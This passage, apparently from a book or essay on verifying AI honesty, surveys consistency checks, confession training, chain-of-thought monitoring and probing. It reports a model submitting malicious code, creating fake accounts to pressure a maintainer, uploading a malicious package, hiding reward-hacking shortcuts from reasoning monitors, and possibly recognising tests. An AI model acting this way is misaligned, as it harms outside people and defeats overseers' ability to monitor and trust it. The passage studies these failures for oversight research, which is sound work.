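A ranking can reward a forecaster for saying something it doesn't believe. Suppose all 100 questions in a test depend on an election that either candidate is equally likely to win. An honest forecaster answers 50% to every question and gets a penalty of 0.25 on each. A gambler answers as though one candidate were certain to win and gets a penalty of zero or one per question. The gambler does worse on average, but half the time it beats the honest forecaster. If two gamblers back opposite candidates, one of them always comes first. A developer who keeps only the top-ranked model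 would then never keep the honest one, even though the scoring rule is proper.

### What consistency can show in advance

Before a question resolves, an operator can check whether the oracle's answers are consistent with one another. The probabilities of an event and its negation must add up to 100%, as must those of any full list of mutually exclusive outcomes. A candidate can't be more likely to win by at least five points than by at least one.

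Forecasting systems often break these rules because they usually answer each question separately. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) tested a forecaster that could search for news and was built on GPT-5.1, a 2025 language model from OpenAI. For each question, another model wrote related ones, such as a question about the opposite outcome, and the forecaster answered them all. A small model trained for this purpose then read the whole group, including the reasoning behind each forecast, and revised the probabilities.

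The average squared error for an event and its negation fell from 0.047 to 0.005, which means that a typical gap between their sum and 100% shrank from about 22 percentage points to about 7. The forecasts also became more accurate. Other ways of making the answers consistent did less for accuracy:

| Method | Change in squared forecasting error | Change in violations for full lists of outcomes |
|---|---|---|
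| Trained model that reads the reasoning | −9.3% | −86% |
| Averaging ten forecasts of the same question | −6.6% | −42% |
| Moving the forecasts to a consistent set | −2.8% | −100% |
| Language model with no special training | +4.0% | −100% |

The two methods that removed every violation produced less accurate forecasts than the two that left some, and one of them made the forecasts worse than before. Without the written reasoning, the trained model's improvement shrank from 9.3% to 2.7%, so the reasoning contained information that the numbers didn't.

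An inconsistency proves that at least one answer is wrong, but not that the system is lying. It may have no settled belief, or may have found different news stories when it searched for each question. The opposite mistake is more serious, because an oracle that answers every question from the same false picture will pass. Suppose it reports these chances for a bank:

| Outcome | What the oracle expects | What it reports |
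|---|---|---|
| A run this week | 25% | 5% |
| A run later this month | 15% | 5% |
| No run this month | 60% | 90% |

The reports add up to 100%. If the operator asks about a run at any time this month, the oracle's answer is 10%, which also fits. More questions of this kind won't expose the oracle. A human simulator would pass this check for the same reason whenever the people it copies have consistent beliefs.

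Honest answers can also fail the check when publishing them changes events. For the newspaper's bank, 10% and 90% are both correct forecasts of a run once published. An oracle asked to publish the chance of a run could honestly say 10%. If it were asked in another town to publish the chance that an identical bank will *avoid* a run, it could also honestly say 10%, because that announcement makes a run 90% likely. The two answers add up to 20% instead of 100%, even though each is correct for the town that reads it. The operator can avoid this false alarm by asking both questions about the same announcement: if the newspaper prints a 10% chance of a run, how likely is a run, and how likely is no run?

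### Asking a system about its own conduct

A system's reports about its plans and conduct are harder to check than its forecasts, because no later event shows what the system intended. Operators can ask it, and researchers have tried several ways to tell when to believe the answer.

The MASK test, described earlier, compares a model's answers under pressure with its answers in a neutral setting. It detects a model that changes its answer under pressure, but it would miss one that gives the same false answer in both settings, because it would record that answer as the model's belief.

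In *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* (2025), Joglekar, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking to follow its answer with a separate report on whether it had obeyed its instructions. They rewarded the report only for honesty, and it had no effect on the reward for the answer, so the model could admit to cheating without losing any reward it had gained by cheating. In tests, the model often reported faults that it had hidden in its answer, and the training made its reports modestly more honest.

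This removes one reason to hide a fault, but a judge still has to decide whether each confession is honest. A judge that can't detect a fault may reward a denial as much as an admission, which is the same problem as in the vault example. A model also can't confess to a fault it doesn't recognise, and a confession made after an action can't prevent that action.

An incident in July 2026 showed how far a model's stated judgement can differ from its conduct. During a hacking exercise run by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real, unrelated software project. It also created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. AISI (2026) says the attempt caused no real-world harm.

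Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the moment before the model submitted the code, with a simulator in place of the internet. In long tasks like this one, the model relies on a summary it writes of its earlier work. The researchers inserted up to 16 pieces of evidence into this summary that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise. In some runs they let the model continue, and in others they asked it directly about the maintainer and the limits of the task.

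After about four edits, the model said more often than not that the attack would harm a real person and was out of bounds. With all 16 edits, it still attacked in every run. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it attacked in three of 25 runs. Six of the seven models the researchers tested this way often carried out attacks that they called harmful when asked. The result depended somewhat on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, three models showed a clear gap between their answers and their actions.

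The researchers had asked what the attack would do, not whether the model was going to carry it out, so its replies were not false predictions of its own conduct and may even have been honest. But the judgement a model gives when asked may not guide what it does halfway through a long task. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that the training meant to make the model behave well may carry over better to direct questions than to long, hard tasks, though they couldn't test this without more details of Anthropic's training.

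A scaffold could also make use of this gap by separately asking the model before every action whether the action is harmful, and blocking it if the model says yes. That would have stopped many attacks in the runs with heavily edited summaries. It would probably not have stopped the original attack, because the model tended to say that the maintainer was simulated when it saw so little of the added evidence.

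The model's arguments that the maintainer was simulated were poor. For example, it often inferred that the maintainer was an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, but a human who used such an assistant would have the same file. The researchers listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument, and all of them favored the conclusion that would have made the attack acceptable. Ordinary confusion should produce mistakes in both directions, so this pattern is reasonable evidence that the model's goal of finishing the task influenced its conclusion.

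### When the reasoning stops mentioning the shortcut

Current models usually write out their reasoning before they answer or act, and operators can read it or have another model monitor it. Järviniemi and colleagues say they could not have understood the incident without this reasoning. However, it often didn't mention harm to real people. Of the runs where models attacked, between 11% and 57% contained any explicit thought about such harm, depending on the model.

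A model's written reasoning can also mislead a monitor by making a harmful action look justified. In a separate incident, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the public site from which most Python software is installed. Anthropic found that the model had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation, despite clear evidence that it was on the real internet. According to Järviniemi and colleagues, one of Anthropic's monitors would probably not have flagged the upload, because the reasoning justified it.

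Training can make the problem worse. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a small Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. The run was not part of any released model. According to figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words associated with cheating became 61% less frequent in the reasoning during training, while signs of cheating in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

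If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, then for every 100 at the start there were 126 at the end, and the number the model didn't mention rose from 11 to 46. The number it did mention fell from 89 to 80, so an operator who counted suspicious words would have thought the model was improving. In a comparable run where the penalty could no longer affect the reasoning, the model kept mentioning cheating at a roughly constant rate, which suggests that the penalty caused the drop. Google therefore avoids penalising what its models write in their reasoning.

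Leaving the reasoning alone may not be enough if a model can choose what to write in it. Cheng reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro, an earlier model, can control its written reasoning better than any current model, and that nobody knew this when it was released because the test didn't exist yet. This ability doesn't show that the model hides anything, but it makes clean reasoning weaker evidence that the model is hiding nothing.

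### Reading internal activity

Researchers can also try to read a model's internal computation instead of its words. A neural network computes many numbers as it produces an answer, and some of them may reflect what the model treats as true. In a common method called probing, researchers record these numbers while the model processes statements they know to be true or false. They then fit a simple formula that uses the numbers to tell the true statements from the false ones, and apply it to statements they can't check.

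Probing doesn't rely on behaviour alone, unlike the training covered by the impossibility theorems. But a probe needs labels, and people can supply them only where they already know the answer. A formula that tracks what is true and one that tracks what people believe will both fit those labels, just as both reporters fitted the training data for the vault. Researchers can test a probe by training a model to hide a known fact and checking whether the probe finds it. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* recommends experiments of this kind, though a method that passes them may still miss facts that a model learns to hide during ordinary training.

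Other tools translate internal activity into text. In *Activation Oracles* (2025), Karvonen, Chua and colleagues trained language models to do this. But the translation is also a report, so operators need a way to check that it matches the activity it describes.

### One false answer, six checks

Suppose an oracle has worked out from payment records that a bank is insolvent. The bank's auditors consider it sound, and the oracle tells the operator that it is sound.

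| Check | It could expose the answer if... | It would miss the answer if... |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration | this and many similar banks openly fail | regulators rescue them, or the records keep the auditors' verdicts |
| Consistency | the oracle also forecasts that the bank will run out of cash | all its answers describe a sound bank |
| Comparison under pressure | it says "insolvent" in a neutral setting | it says "sound" in every setting |
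| Confession | it recognises a fault and has learned to admit similar ones | the judge who trained it shared the auditors' mistakes |
| Written reasoning | the reasoning discusses the payment records | the reasoning cites only the audit |
| Internal activity | the tool detects the oracle's own conclusion | the tool has learned to detect what auditors believe |

If the oracle is a human simulator, the third and fourth checks are nearly useless, because it gives the same answer in every setting and the people who judge its confessions share the error. Its forecasts are more promising to check. The operator can ask both whether the bank is sound and how much cash it will hold on Friday. Developers can train the cash forecasts on later bank records, which don't depend on what the auditors think. If the oracle calls the bank sound but forecasts that its cash will run out, the operator has a reason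 to investigate before Friday. This works only while the records can be trusted. In the vault example, the AI could tamper with the camera, and the measurement meant to settle the question would be false.

Most of these checks also assume that a system behaves the same way when it suspects a test. Järviniemi and colleagues ran eight models through 100 simulated hacking exercises. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, compared with 0.3% for its successor, Mythos 5.1, and none for Anthropic's Opus 5.5. But Mythos 5 mentioned that it might be in an alignment test in only 2% of its runs, while Anthropic's newer models did so much more often. The researchers therefore can't tell how much of the improvement comes from better behaviour and how much from better recognition of tests.

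For ordinary questions, an operator can avoid this problem with the random checks described earlier, which are chosen only after the oracle has replied. As with a forecaster that vets plans, the operator should also keep some of the checks out of training, because penalizing a model based on probes or confessions could teach it to get past them.
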